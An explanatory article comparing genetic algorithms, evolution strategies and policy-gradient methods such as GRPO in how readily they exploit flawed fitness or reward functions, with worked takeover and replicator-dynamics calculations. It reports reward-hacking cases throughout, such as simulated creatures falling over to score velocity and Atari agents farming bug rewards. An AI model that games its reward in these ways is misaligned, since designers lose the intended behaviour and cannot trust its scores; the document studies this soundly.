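# Whether evolutionary search exploits flaws in a fitness function more readily than gradient descent

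## What is being compared, and what counts as exploiting a flaw?

Evolutionary search and gradient descent are two families of computer methods for improving a design, a program or a neural network against a numerical score. Evolutionary search varies candidates at random, scores them, and builds the next candidates from the better ones. Gradient methods calculate or estimate which small change would raise the score fastest, and make that change. The same procedure is called descent when the number is an error and ascent when it is a score. Both families depend on the scoring rule, and a badly written rule can reward something its author never wanted. Engineers now use both on language models, so it matters whether one of them finds such flaws more readily.

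In a well-known case from 1994, Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving the joints. He wanted them to move over land. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes, reports that each creature was scored on its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. In the first attempts, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over at the start of each trial. Falling turned a tall body's potential energy into speed, and some creatures somersaulted to keep the speed up a little longer. The problem was fixed by letting each body settle before the clock started, so that its initial stance added nothing to the score. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims uses the phrase "unexpected methods of cheating"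 for outtakes from the project, but the falling creatures broke no rule, since the fitness function rewarded velocity.

The rule that turned ten seconds of motion into a number is a fitness function. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, researchers call the same thing a reward function. The intended objective is what Sims wanted, creatures that move under their own power, and the fitness function measures it imperfectly. An exploit is a solution that raises the score without serving the intended objective. Finding one is also called reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes it as an easy solution that "formally maximizes" the objective but perverts the designer's intent. The paper distinguishes reward hacking from negative side effects. A robot that breaks a vase while carrying a box across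 the room has still done its job, so the broken vase is a side effect. A cleaning robot that disables its own vision so that it registers no mess has found an exploit.

There is also a formal version. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, take a true reward function, a proxy that stands in for it, and a set of policies, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. The pair of rewards is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

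J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the total reward that a policy earns on average. In their toy case a robot can clean any of three equally valuable rooms. If the proxy pays only for the attic, then cleaning the attic alone beats cleaning the bedroom and kitchen by 1 to 0 on the proxy, and loses by 1 to 2 on the true reward. If the proxy pays for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists. But they also prove that when the set contains every policy, including those that choose actions at random, the only unhackable pairs are uninteresting ones: either the two rewards rank all policies alike, or one of them is constant.

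So almost any fitness function has a flaw, at least in this strict sense. By this definition, hackability depends on the scorer and the available policies, regardless of the path a search takes through them. A comparison of evolution with gradient descent can therefore only be about whether a search reaches the bad policy and what happens when it does.

### Four ways to climb a score

A genetic algorithm (GA) is the easiest to describe. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, used a bare version, with a population of about a thousand, to train neural networks of more than four million parameters to play Atari games. In each generation the algorithm scores every network, keeps the top T as parents and discards the rest, which is truncation selection. To make a child it picks one of the parents at random and adds noise to all its parameters:

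θ′ = θ + σε,

where θ is the parent's list of parameters, ε is Gaussian noise and σ is the mutation size. One place in the new population goes to an unaltered copy of the best network (elitism). Many GAs also recombine two parents, though this one did not. Apart from that one copy, the margin of victory counts for nothing: a network that barely makes the cut has as many children, on average, as the champion.

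An evolution strategy (ES) carries no population from one round to the next, only a centre. In the version of Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, each round draws n random perturbations ε₁ to εₙ, scores the network at each point θ + σεᵢ, and moves the centre:

θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ.

F is the score and α the step size. Each update moves the centre towards the high-scoring perturbations and then discards all the perturbations. This procedure climbs the smoothed objective, which is the average score over the distribution of perturbed parameters, rather than the score at the centre. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied nearly the same update to language models of up to eight billion parameters, with only 30 perturbations per round. They first rescaled the scores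 in each round to a mean of zero, so that a below-average perturbation moves the centre away from it.

A policy gradient starts from a network that gives a probability to each possible action. It samples some actions, collects the reward, and changes the parameters so that those actions become more probable in proportion to the reward that followed. The step is an estimate of

E[ R(a) ∇ log p(a; θ) ],

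with R(a) the reward for the actions a, p(a; θ) the probability that the network gave them, and ∇ the derivative with respect to the parameters. As Salimans and colleagues point out, a policy gradient and an ES both need noise to find a direction; the policy gradient puts it into the actions and the ES puts it into the parameters.

For language models the two predominant versions are PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how far one update can shift the probabilities, and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as a variant of PPO. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each with its peers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the comparison as

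Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

the reward of answer i minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive A more probable and the others less so. If one answer in four earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the winner gets +1.73 and each loser −0.58. The arithmetic is no different if the winner's point came from an exploit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than its relatives, because an answer's value is entirely relative to its peers. That makes it look a good deal like selection within a small population.

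Direct gradient ascent follows the derivative of the score itself:

x ← x + α ∇F(x).

Gradient descent requires a differentiable scorer. If the scorer is a neural network, such as one trained to predict a molecule's properties, one backward pass gives the slope of the score for every number in the candidate at once. If the scorer counts how many tests a program passes, the slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it gives no direction for improving the program.

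### "Gradient descent" covers two different cases

Confusing policy gradients with direct gradient ascent undermines the comparison between evolution and gradient descent, because a policy gradient differentiates the policy but never the scorer. Such and colleagues note that neither policy gradients nor evolution strategies need a derivative of the reward function, which may be a whole simulator. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that the estimator multiplies the derivative of a log-probability by the score, which it treats as a plain number. The score can therefore be discontinuous or have no derivative at all, and the estimator ignores its slope even where one exists. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) likewise divides gradient estimators into those that differentiate the distribution from which the samples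 come and those that differentiate the cost.

A policy gradient therefore gets the same information from the scorer as a GA does, which is a number for each candidate. An experiment in which GRPO exploits a set of software tests more than evolution does would be very weak evidence about direct gradient ascent on a neural-network scorer, and vice versa.

Asadulaev and colleagues use an older result about policies that add noise to a mean action. If the reward is differentiable, the estimator that ignores its gradient and the one that uses it have the same expected value. Their variance can still differ, and so can the number of samples needed to estimate the direction. Both follow the gradient of the reward averaged over the noise, whereas plain gradient ascent follows the gradient at a single point. The two cases therefore differ little when the scorer is smooth and the actions are noisy,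 and a lot when the scorer jumps, because then only the estimator that ignores the gradient works.

### Two yardsticks: best-of-n and KL divergence

Best-of-n draws n candidates from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest score. The winner doesn't affect later draws, so an exploit that the model produces once in a thousand draws stays that rare however long the process runs. With n = 1,000, the chance that at least one draw contains the exploit is still 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and if it outscores every candidate that doesn't exploit the flaw, it is selected whenever it appears. Best-of-n is therefore a good baseline. If a GA or a policy gradient starts from the same model, uses the same number of evaluations and exploits the scorer more, the excess comes from what the method carries over between rounds.

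KL divergence measures how far a trained model's output distribution has moved from that of the starting model. For each output, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over the outputs of the trained model:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E over x from π of log( π(x) / π₀(x) ).

An unchanged model has a KL divergence of zero from the starting model. If the model now always gives an answer that the starting model gave with a probability of one in a thousand, the divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9. The usual form of GRPO subtracts a multiple of this quantity from its objective, so an exploit that the starting model would hardly ever produce is favored only if its extra reward exceeds the penalty. KL divergence requires two probability distributions over the same outputs, so it can't be applied to Sims's creatures or to much of the older evolutionary work.

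### What "more prone" can mean

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 anecdotes from across machine learning in *AI Finds A Way*, and call models trained with reinforcement learning "exceptionally prone" to hacking their objectives. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) is a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model rewrites programs under evolutionary selection. The paper describes reward hacking as common in many reinforcement-learning and evolutionary systems. Neither claim comes with a rate, and it is not obvious what such a rate would measure.

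One possible measure of how readily a method exploits flaws is its chance of finding any exploit per evaluation. The unit has to be evaluations rather than rounds because one experiment may score a thousand networks per round and another thirty. A second measure is how fast an exploit spreads once a single candidate has it. The two measures can easily rank methods differently. Suppose method A finds an exploit in nine runs out of ten, but the exploit takes a hundred rounds to dominate, which leaves plenty of time for somebody to notice it. Method B finds the exploit in one run out of ten, but produces nothing else five rounds later. Method A exploits the flaw more readily by the first measure, and method B does by the second.

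The third candidate is the loss on the intended objective, and here the ranking of methods depends on what the comparison holds equal. Skalse and colleagues illustrate how a run on a hackable proxy typically goes: the proxy and the true reward rise together at first, then the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. A method that has done little optimisation is still in the first phase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at a KL divergence of 10 method A has a proxy score of 0.60 and a true reward of 0.55, while method B has a proxy score of 0.90 and a true reward of 0.40. At equal KL divergence, B looks worse. Suppose also that A reaches a proxy score of 0.90 at a KL divergence of 30, by which point its true reward has fallen to 0.35. At equal proxy score, A is worse. A looked safer at the lower KL divergence because it had optimised the proxy less, and a method that optimises poorly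 enough will pass almost any test for exploits.

The right basis of comparison depends on the purpose. Someone who trains until the score reaches a target should compare methods at equal score, while someone who works within a fixed KL budget should compare them at equal KL divergence. A claim that one method "hacks less" is hard to use unless the reader knows which basis was used.

### Local optima and overfitting

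A search can also fail without exploiting a flaw, by getting stuck at a local optimum, a point from which every small change lowers the score even though better solutions exist further off. A creature that shuffles along slowly, and that no small mutation improves, is stuck in this way. It walks poorly and scores poorly, whereas the falling creature scores highly without walking at all. A stronger search may improve on the shuffling creature, but it will probably only make the falling creature taller.

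Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, warns that a search can settle on unwanted behaviour at a local optimum even when the fitness function is correct, so unwanted behaviour alone does not prove an exploit. A behaviour can also be both an exploit and a local optimum, as falling over is if the first clumsy steps towards walking are slower than a fall. An exploit need not earn the highest possible score. Skalse and colleagues note that some of the recorded cases are not optimal even by the proxy.

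Overfitting is a fit to the accidents of the particular cases used for scoring, whereas Amodei and colleagues define a wrong objective as one that leads to harmful results even with perfect learning and infinite data. Scoring a candidate on new cases can therefore help tell the two apart. The falling creature will fall and score highly in every new simulation, while a controller tuned to the bumps in one patch of ground will score badly on the next patch. This test works less well for a learned scorer, meaning a trained model that serves as the fitness function. Its errors may come from too little data, as in overfitting, but they are a fixed part of the fitness function during the search. Amodei and colleagues list mistakenly high values in a learned reward function among the sources of reward hacking, so it seems sensible to count a candidate that scores well because of such a value as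 an exploit.

### Lehman's open question

In his chapter for researchers in evolutionary computation, Lehman also asks whether their methods raise different kinds of safety problem from the rest of machine learning. He says they might, because evolutionary methods do not formally follow gradients and some of them produce their results by a divergent process with no explicit objective. He leaves the question open, and considers it unclear whether the safety research popular in machine learning at the time would apply to evolutionary methods.

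Only the first reason bears on exploits, because a search without an explicit objective has no score to inflate. That reason describes a GA but not really an ES, which Such and colleagues class as gradient-based because it approximates the gradient of the reward in parameter space. Lehman was also asking about kinds of problem, whereas "more readily" refers to rates. Evolution could exploit the same flaws as gradient descent more often, or different flaws equally often. The published record is a poor guide to both kinds and rates because, as Lehman notes, experimenters usually find a bad fitness function early, fix it, and leave the failure out of the paper.

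## Does selection by score alone favour exploits?

A genetic algorithm keeps whatever scores highest, however the candidate earned its score, as Sims's program kept the falling creatures. The same is true of a policy gradient when the reward depends only on the outcome, because both methods receive only a number for each candidate. Selection by score alone is therefore no reason to suspect evolution more than a policy gradient. Direct gradient ascent also uses the slope of the score, but the slope of a faulty score carries no extra information about what the designer wanted.

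A policy gradient can even promote behaviour that was never scored. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to imitate two characters equally often. Alice answers multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt is labelled A and refuses to answer when it is labelled B. Bob does the reverse, and the questions are the same under both labels. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO on A prompts alone, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A prompts and fell from 40% to zero on B prompts.

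That reward had no term for names, refusals or B prompts. The refusals aren't an exploit, since they earned no reward, but they came with the policy that did, much as a GA copies all of a parent's parameters, including those that didn't raise its score. So both methods can preserve traits that didn't contribute to the score. They could still differ in how fast a high scorer takes over and in how much the size of its lead matters.

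### Takeover in a genetic algorithm

If only the top 5% of a population of 1,000 reproduce, 50 parents must produce 1,000 children, so each leaves 20 on average. If one individual has an exploit that outscores everything else, and every child of a carrier inherits it intact, the next generation has 20 carriers and the one after it has 400. Carriers then fill all 50 parental places, so the third generation consists entirely of carriers.

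Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, call the number of generations this takes the takeover time. They calculate it for several kinds of selection, leaving out mutation. In tournament selection, the algorithm draws s individuals at random and lets the best of them reproduce, and the takeover time for a population of n is roughly

(ln n + ln ln n) / ln s.

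With n = 1,000, takeover takes about 13 generations for tournaments of two and 3 for tournaments of 20. The three-generation takeover therefore results from the harsh cut-off. A GA with gentler selection would give an observer about four times as long to notice the exploit.

Real children are not perfect copies, so let q be the probability that a carrier's child still has a working exploit. While carriers are few, each one leaves 20q carriers on average, so the exploit spreads only if 20q > 1, or q > 5%. Goldberg and Deb give the general form of this condition, in which the net growth factor is the growth due to selection multiplied by the fraction that survives mutation and recombination.

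At q = 0.5 the number of carriers goes from 1 to 10 to 100 and then stays near 500, because half the children lose the exploit even when every parent has it. At q = 0.1 each carrier produces two carriers on average, but the line still dies out by chance about 18% of the time. At q = 0.02 the line is certain to die out unless mutation produces the exploit again. So a fragile exploit, one that a small random change usually breaks, can score highest whenever it appears and still fail to spread.

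Elitism changes this, because the preserved champion keeps the exploit from dying out as long as the score is repeatable. At q = 0.02, the number of carriers then averages about 1.7 in 1,000, so the exploit still doesn't take over the population. But an engineer who takes the best individual as the result of the run gets the exploit anyway. A GA with a preserved champion needs to find an exploit only once, whereas with a policy gradient the exploit has to become probable in the policy before it matters much. This asymmetry comes from keeping the champion, though, and best-of-n has it too.

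Plant and animal breeders measure how harsh a cut-off is by the selection intensity, which is the average score of the selected parents minus the population average, in standard deviations. For normally distributed scores, it equals the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off divided by the fraction selected (Walsh 2023, *Short-Term Selection Response*, lecture notes on quantitative genetics). The intensity is 0.80 when the top half is kept, 1.40 for the top 20%, 2.06 for the top 5% and 2.67 for the top 1%. The returns diminish quickly, since going from 5% to 1% discards four-fifths of the parents but raises the intensity by less than a third.

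High intensity doesn't guarantee a response, because children may not resemble their parents. The breeder's equation is

R = h²S,

where S is the parents' lead over the population average, R is the resulting change in the average of the next generation, and h² is the heritability, the share of the parents' lead that reaches the children. (For clones, Walsh replaces h² with a broader measure, H², which also counts combinations of genes that sexual reproduction would break up.) With a heritability of 0.25 and the top 5% reproducing, the average moves by about half a standard deviation per generation.

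To apply the equation to exploits, suppose that each candidate's score is the sum of its true quality and an error, and that the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Then, on average, half of the selected parents' lead in score over the whole population comes from quality and half from error. A stricter cut-off increases both halves equally. This model is the simplest statistical form of Goodhart's law, which Skalse and colleagues describe as the principle that optimising a proxy tends to produce perverse results.

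An error in the score persists only if the children inherit it. A lucky draw in a noisy test disappears at the next scoring, but children do inherit an exploit, so exploits accumulate alongside quality. This calculation suits small errors spread across the whole population. The takeover calculation is a better guide for a single bug worth a million points, which is far outside any normal distribution.

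### Takeover in a policy gradient

Consider a policy with only two actions, an honest one and an exploit. Let p be the probability of the exploit and Δ the amount by which its reward r₁ exceeds the honest reward r₀. A softmax policy turns an unrestricted parameter into a probability. With two actions one parameter is enough, the log-odds θ:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), so that dp/dθ = p(1 − p).

The average reward is r₀ + pΔ, and its derivative with respect to θ is Δp(1 − p). If the steps are small, training follows this derivative almost continuously:

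dθ/dt = Δ p(1 − p),

dp/dt = p(1 − p) · dθ/dt = Δ p²(1 − p)².

Here t is the number of steps times the step size. While the exploit is rare, its probability grows at a rate of about Δp². One factor of p arises because a rare action hardly affects the average reward, and the other because shifting θ by a given amount hardly changes a small probability.

The natural gradient removes one of these factors. It divides the ordinary gradient by the Fisher information, a measure of how much a change in the parameter changes the policy's output distribution. In this case the Fisher information is p(1 − p), which leaves

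dθ/dt = Δ,

dp/dt = Δ p(1 − p).

The exploit's lead over the average reward r̄ is (1 − p)Δ, so the last line is the same as dp/dt = p(r₁ − r̄). This is the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, in which each type's share of a population grows in proportion to its present share and its lead over the average. Barzdukas and colleagues derive the same result for a mixture of any number of fixed policies. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) found in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* that the softmax policy gradient differs from the replicator equation by an extra factor of the action's own probability.

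The factor makes a large difference when an exploit is rare. With Δ = 1 and a starting probability of one in a thousand, the plain gradient needs about 1,013 units of time to bring the exploit to 50%, and the natural gradient needs 6.9. From one in a million, the figures are about a million and 13.8. Growth under the plain gradient is also very uneven, with 905 of the 1,013 units passing before the exploit reaches 1%. Someone who checked a few dozen outputs now and then would probably miss it during that time. Skalse and colleagues note that reward hacking can set in suddenly, and this is one way it could happen, though surely not the only one.

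A GA multiplies the carriers of an exploit by a roughly constant factor per generation until every parent carries it, so it behaves like the replicator equation rather than the plain gradient. Under the replicator equation, the population average of any trait rises at a rate equal to the trait's covariance with the score. If the score is again quality plus an independent error, quality and error rise in proportion to their variances, as in the breeder's calculation. So a GA and a natural policy gradient that start with the same mix of candidates initially take the same proportion of their gains from error. The GA might make those gains in fewer steps, but it doesn't favour exploits more than the natural policy gradient does.

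### Rare actions and common ones

With more than two actions, a plain policy gradient can first move towards a suboptimal action. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The second action is more probable than the best one, so its parameter grows faster and the policy moves towards it. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) reports that the plain gradient then needs over 7,000 iterations to move away from that action. The 2020 paper finds that if the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy converges quickly and is already close to the best action after 100 iterations. These calculations use exact gradients, so sampling noise does not cause the delay.

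Neither paper is about exploits, but the example can be read that way if the action worth 1.0 is an exploit and the one worth 0.9 is honest success. The plain gradient then stays on honest success for thousands of iterations because that was more common at the start. Suppose a GA starts with the same mixture of 10 exploiters, 50 honest individuals and 940 failures, with perfect inheritance and the top 5% reproducing. The first parents are the 10 exploiters and 40 of the honest individuals, so the next generation has 200 exploiters. These fill all 50 parental places, and all 1,000 individuals in the generation after that are exploiters.

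The trap can last much longer than 7,000 iterations. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) analyses a constructed problem in which the parameter for the best action keeps falling throughout early training. In a milder case, Hennes and colleagues had a learner play a coin-matching game against an opponent that switched sides after 40% of the rounds. By then the newly correct action had become rare, and the policy gradient was slow to bring it back. Hedge, an algorithm equivalent to a discrete version of the replicator equation, adapted quickly.

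This slowness delays rare honest solutions as much as rare exploits, so it is not a safety feature. It favours whatever the policy already does often, which would be cheating if the starting model cheats in 5% of its answers and solves the problem properly in 1%.

An exploit and an honest solution often earn the same reward, for example when both pass every test. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that among policies tied for the highest reward, the plain gradient keeps widening the lead of whichever was more probable at the start, provided that some other policy in the mixture does worse. The natural gradient leaves their ratio unchanged. In a GA that breaks ties at random, their shares drift, but selection favours neither. So when the scorer is pass-or-fail and the model already cheats more often than it solves the task honestly, only the plain policy gradient of these three methods systematically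 favours the exploit.

How far do these rates carry over to a large network? For a network with any number of parameters, and the same two reward levels, the calculation gives

dp/dt = Δ p² ‖∇ log p‖²,

where the last factor is the squared length of the gradient of log p. The p² is still there, but the other factor can be large, and it changes during training. Networks also share parameters between behaviours, so practice on one task may make an exploit more probable on another. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients, alter the rate again.

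Sampling also matters, because at p = 0.001 and eight samples per step, the exploit appears about once in 125 steps, and nothing directly reinforces it in between. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) points out that a sampled replicator update must weight each action by the inverse of its probability, while in the softmax policy gradient this correction cancels out. The replicator update therefore has higher variance, and its theoretically smooth growth would in practice look like long waits and very large jumps.

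### How much the size of the lead matters

The comparisons so far assumed a modest reward. A bug can yield far more, as one in the Atari game Qbert did with close to a million points, and the methods respond very differently to a reward that large. The table below shows one update for an exploit that appears once while every other candidate scores 100. The policy gradient subtracts the usual score of 100 from each reward and has a step size of 0.001.

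| Update rule | Exploit scores 101 | Exploit scores 1,000,100 |
|---|---|---|
| GA, top 5% of 1,000 reproduce | 20 children | 20 children |
| GA, 1,000 individuals, children in proportion to score | 1.01 children | 909 children |
| ES, top 50 of 798 averaged by rank | 8% of the weight | 8% of the weight |
| Policy gradient, raw reward | log-odds rise by 0.001 | log-odds rise by 1,000 |
| GRPO, group of 8 | advantage of 2.6 | advantage of 2.6 |

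A GA that selects by rank gives the million-point bug the same advantage as any other top score. If reproduction is proportional to score, which Goldberg and Deb also analyse, the bug takes over nine-tenths of the population in one generation, while an exploit with a 1% lead gains almost nothing. The raw policy gradient is the most sensitive to the size of the score. A single sample of the bug raises its log-odds by 1,000, which takes any ordinary starting probability to almost 1. The p² rule makes this gradient slow when an exploit's lead is small, but it is the fastest of the methods when the reward has no upper limit.

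Rank has a similar effect in an evolution strategy. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained Atari players with a simple ES that scores 798 perturbed networks in each round and moves the centre to a weighted average of the best 50. The weights depend only on rank, and the best network gets about 8% of the total. The other 49 supply the rest, so one perturbation can't take over the way a GA's best individual can. Chrabaszcz and colleagues note that the ES of Salimans and colleagues also replaces scores with ranks, which makes the update independent of the scores' scale and reduces the influence of outliers. If the update used raw scores, an ES would move sharply towards a million-point perturbation, much as the policy gradient does.

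GRPO gets its figure in the table from normalisation. Suppose that one answer in a group of G earns some extra reward and the others tie. On a scale where the winner has 1 and the rest have 0, the mean is 1/G and the standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G. The winner's advantage is

(1 − 1/G) / (√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1),

or about 2.6 for G = 8 and 7.9 for G = 64. The size of the reward has cancelled out. If the update averages over the group, the expected growth of a very rare exploit is about √(G − 1) · p², so GRPO keeps the square of p and loses Δ. With eight samples, an exploit that pays 0.01 more than its tied rivals grows as fast as one that pays 100 more. Under the raw policy gradient with Δ = 0.01 it would grow some 260 times more slowly. Normalisation thus restrains huge exploits and promotes tiny ones, at least when the honest answers tie. When they vary a lot, a small lead disappears among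 them.

Normalisation also differs from ranking in how it treats the other answers in a group. If one answer scores a million and seven honest ones score from 0 to 6, the outlier inflates the standard deviation so much that all seven honest answers get an advantage of about −0.38, identical to four decimal places. The update for that prompt then no longer distinguishes good honest answers from poor ones, whereas ranking would have kept them in order.

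Reward clipping, which is common in reinforcement learning on Atari games, limits outliers by capping each reward at a fixed maximum. Because it caps individual rewards and not the total, it can change which behaviour scores best. If a bug gives a million points in 100 rewards of 10,000, clipping at 1 reduces the total to 100, and normal play that collects 150 1-point rewards in the same time scores higher. If the bug gives one point at a time, clipping has no effect. Clipping can also create a new flaw, because ten 1-point rewards now outscore one 50-point reward.

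Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip rewards. They report that their players therefore concentrated on high-reward behaviour, sometimes at the expense of the main aim of the game. In Space Invaders, the mother ship appears only periodically, and the best player hit it every time. In Alien, the player picked up an item that made it invincible, then waited where enemies appear and collected rewards for eliminating them. The unclipped reward would have favoured the same behaviour under a policy gradient, so these results alone don't show that evolution was the cause. Comparing an unclipped ES with a clipped policy gradient changes both the fitness function and the search method.

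### Rewards for single steps

A GA or an ES reduces a whole game to one number. A policy gradient can do the same, and often does with language models, where a single reward covers a complete answer. But when rewards arrive during the episode, a policy gradient can use their timing. If a bug produces a reward at step 500 of 1,000, no later action can have caused it, so the update can exclude those actions when assigning credit for that reward. This narrows down what triggered the bug, so step-by-step rewards probably help a policy gradient learn an exploit that is rewarded promptly.

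Delayed exploits are different because many reinforcement-learning methods discount future rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay. At a factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for 0.7% of its value. The policy gradient therefore gives almost no weight to an exploit that needs a long, unrewarding set-up, whereas a GA counts its full score. Chrabaszcz and colleagues list not having to tune the discount carefully as a strength of evolution strategies, since it allows more long-term foresight, and that foresight would extend to long-term exploits.

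In both cases the timing shows when a reward arrived, but not whether the behaviour behind it was legitimate. A designer can instead reward only the steps that a checker judges legitimate. That is a better fitness function, and a GA could select on the total of the same rewards.

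## When do evolution and gradient descent find the same solutions?

An evolution strategy doesn't calculate derivatives, but under some conditions it moves a network in the same direction as gradient descent. If the two methods take the same steps from the same starting point, they will exploit the same flaws in the fitness function.

### The evolution-strategy update is a gradient

The smoothed objective is

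J(θ) = E[ f(θ + σε) ],

where f is the score and E the average over the standard normal noise ε. Write z for the perturbed parameters θ + σε. They follow a normal distribution centred on θ, and if φ is its density,

J(θ) = ∫ f(z) φ(z − θ) dz.

The centre θ now appears only in the density. Moving it changes how often each z comes up but not what z scores, so the derivative applies to φ, and f doesn't need to have one. For a normal density with standard deviation σ, the derivative with respect to θ is

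∇φ(z − θ) = φ(z − θ) · (z − θ)/σ².

Since (z − θ)/σ² is the same as ε/σ, the result is

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) · E[ f(θ + σε) ε ].

Salimans and colleagues' update estimates this from n random draws. The derivation assumes raw scores. Replacing them with ranks changes the objective and makes the comparison with the ordinary gradient less exact.

How far J differs from f depends on σ. If f is smooth, then for small σ

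f(θ + σε) ≈ f(θ) + σ ε·∇f + (σ²/2) εᵀHε,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. The middle term averages to zero, because ε points one way as often as the other. The average of εᵀHε is the sum of H's diagonal entries, written tr H. So

J ≈ f + (σ²/2) tr H,

∇J ≈ ∇f + (σ²/2) ∇(tr H).

The evolution strategy therefore follows the ordinary gradient plus a curvature term, which pushes the centre from sharp peaks towards flatter ones. Halving σ cuts that term to a quarter.

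For a network that chooses its actions at random, if f is the average reward, a policy gradient estimates ∇f. An ES with a small σ therefore has the same expected direction as a policy gradient, whether the reward comes from an exploit or from the intended behavior. In the two-action policy, when the exploit has a probability of 0.001, the curvature term adds 0.5% to the slope if σ is 0.1 and 50% if σ is 1 (the exact increase for σ = 1 is 64%, because the expansion drops the higher terms). So an ES with a small σ picks up a rare exploit as slowly as the plain policy gradient does, and much more slowly than a genetic algorithm.

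The expansion fails when the score jumps. If the score is 1 when a certain parameter is positive and 0 otherwise, the slope of f is zero on both sides of the jump. J still rises smoothly across it, with a slope of 0.24/σ at a distance of one σ below, so the ES has a direction to follow. Shrinking σ doesn't help, because the perturbations then stop reaching the jump. A policy gradient's noise also smooths out jumps, but noise in the actions may not produce the same behaviours as noise in the parameters.

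### Is an evolution strategy just finite differences?

The finite-difference method estimates a slope by changing the parameters slightly and dividing the change in score by the size of the step. The code for an ES looks much the same. In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018) argue that the two methods nevertheless differ, because an ES maximises J, which is higher for parameters whose neighbours also score well. They support this with toy landscapes and a simulated humanoid. In *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2019) respond with a proof that the two methods converge as the number of parameters grows.

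Their version of finite differences draws the same Gaussian perturbations as the ES. If v = σε is one perturbation and ‖v‖ its length, the two methods average these quantities:

finite differences: v · ( f(θ + v) − f(θ) ) / ‖v‖²

evolution strategy: v · f(θ + v)

The division by ‖v‖² matters very little in high dimensions. The length of a Gaussian vector with d entries is close to σ√d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7σ. For a million parameters, the length is about 1,000σ with a standard deviation of 0.07%, so the division rescales every term by practically the same amount. It also doesn't matter that one formula subtracts f(θ). The perturbations average to zero, so subtracting a constant affects only the noise, and this part of the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of perturbations.

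The proof does not require σ to be small, so it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. Lehman and colleagues have in mind traditional finite differences, which use tiny perturbations. With the large perturbations of an ES, finite differences follow the slope of J too. Raisbeck and colleagues acknowledge that the shared estimate approximates the ordinary gradient only when σ is small, and that a whole perturbation is much longer than σ. The humanoid's controller had about 167,000 weights and the ES used σ = 0.02, so each perturbation was about 8 units long.

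The two groups agree on the mathematics but disagree on whether an ES can still optimise well when σ is too large for its estimate to match the ordinary gradient. Raisbeck and colleagues consider this unlikely. The humanoid test is evidence against their view, because the ES produced controllers that withstood random changes to their weights far better than those from TRPO, a policy gradient method. An ES that merely followed the ordinary gradient would probably not have produced such robust controllers, though TRPO differs from an ES in more than the size of σ.

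### Mutation and selection in a single lineage

An ES averages over all its perturbations, so a link to gradients is not very surprising. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, found one for a method that only ever keeps or rejects a mutant. It works on a single network with parameters x and a loss U, which is a score to minimise. Each step adds Gaussian noise of size σ to every parameter and keeps the mutant with probability

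min(1, e^(−βΔU)),

where ΔU is the change in the loss. An improvement always survives. A worse mutant survives sometimes, and less often the larger β is.

To see why this produces a gradient, take a small mutation v and its mirror image −v, which are equally likely. If v raises the loss by a small amount g, then −v lowers it by about g. The rule always accepts −v, and accepts v with a probability of about 1 − βg. The average of the two moves is −½βg·v, a small step downhill. Over all possible mutations, the average step is

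−(βσ²/2) ∇U,

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. The randomness of the mutations adds noise. If the rule rejects every mutant that raises the loss, the average step still points straight down the gradient, but its length is about 0.4σ however steep the slope.

Whitelam and colleagues checked this on two networks that had to reproduce a sine wave, one with 90 weights and a deeper one with 7,489 weights and eight hidden layers. Single evolutionary runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent. For the deeper network, averaging the weights from 100 runs gave essentially the same network as gradient descent. With mutations a thousand times larger, the correspondence no longer held.

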